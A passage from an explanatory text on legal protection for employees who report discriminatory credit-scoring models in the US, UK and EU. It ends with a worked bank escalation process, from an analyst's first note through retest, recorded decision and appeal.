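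Another part of Dodd-Frank, which matters more to lenders, protects employees who tell their employer or a regulator about something they reasonably believe breaks consumer financial law. If an analyst reports that an input lowers approvals for one ethnic group, her employer now has a stronger argument that she had no reason to think this was illegal, because of the change to Regulation B on disparate impact. Changes like this can therefore weaken protection for employees who look for discrimination.

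The analyst would have a stronger case in the UK, where unjustified indirect discrimination is clearly unlawful. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or another listed wrong, and that the disclosure is in the public interest. The protection applies even if they are mistaken or report only to their employer.

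In the EU, organisations with 50 or more staff must have internal whistleblowing channels and policies to protect the people who use them, according to U4, a research centre that studies corruption. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. But the act's duties for credit scoring don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank analyst who finds that reviewers have no power to change a credit score may not be able to report this as a breach of the act, though she might be able to report it as a breach of the GDPR.

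None of these laws gives general protection to someone who raises an ethical concern about lawful conduct. The payday lender's employee who objected to payday lending itself had no breach to report if the loans were legal. A data scientist who thinks her bank should have chosen a fairer model may also have no breach to report if the law allows either model. In the EU, an employee can also report conduct that defeats the purpose of certain rules, which helps in some borderline cases.

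A firm can reduce this gap by promising in its policies not to punish anyone for raising an honest concern, even if the conduct they report is legal. In the UK, the FCA already requires larger banks and insurers to accept internal reports about breaches of the firm's own policies. If a bank's policy said that the committee must see every tested model that narrows an approval gap, hiding one would be a breach that staff could report. An employee might still find it hard to enforce the bank's promise in court. The bank should also state in its separation agreements that former employees remain free to speak to regulators.

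### From first note to recorded decision

Suppose an analyst at the electrician's bank finds that one input, applicants' time at their current address, lowers approvals for an ethnic group. In the earlier example, removing this input made approval rates more equal. Her concern could go through these steps, with deadlines counted in working days from her first note.

| Step | Owner | Deadline | What goes on record | Appeal |
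|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | Analyst | Day 1 | What she found and what she doesn't know | She can send it to a validator if she doesn't trust the model owner |
| Reply | Model owner | Day 10 | A change, a rejection with reasons, or a test | To a validator, automatically if the reply is late |
| Retest | Validator, who can pause the launch | Day 20 | Results for both versions, with any dissent | The analyst or the owner can send an objection to the committee |
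| Decision | Chief risk officer, with the committee's advice | Day 30 | The choice, the reasons and any objection overruled | To the board's risk committee within five days |
| Decision on appeal | Board's risk committee | Day 45 | Its answer to each objection | None inside the bank; staff can contact the regulator at any stage |
| Check of results | Model owner | Six months after launch | Approval and default rates for both groups | To internal audit |

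In her note, the analyst says she doesn't know whether the input predicts default or mostly identifies people who rent. On day 8, the model owner rejects the concern because removing the input would slightly increase defaults. She thinks this ignores the applicants who lose loans, and appeals.

The validator pauses the launch and runs both versions on the same 1,000 applicants from the affected group. Without the input, 80 people whom the model had refused get approved, and 20 whom it had approved get refused. If the input had no consistent effect on this group, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The gap between 80 and 20, in standard errors, is

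(80 − 20) / √(80 + 20) = 6

which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. She also finds that the input adds little to the prediction once the model knows an applicant's payment history.

One developer still disagrees. He writes in the report that the test data come from good economic years and that people who have moved recently may be more likely to default in a recession. The validator can't disprove this because the bank has no recent recession data. She includes his objection unchanged.

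On day 30 the chief risk officer decides to launch the model without the input. She writes that the small expected rise in defaults doesn't justify refusing so many more people from one group, and that the developer's concern about a recession is a reason to monitor the loans closely. If defaults exceed the forecast by half a percentage point, the committee has to review the decision. The analyst and the developer each get a copy of her reasons. The head of lending has five days to appeal and decides not to.

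If the chief risk officer had kept the input, the analyst could have appealed to the board's risk committee and had an answer by day 45, nine weeks after her first note.
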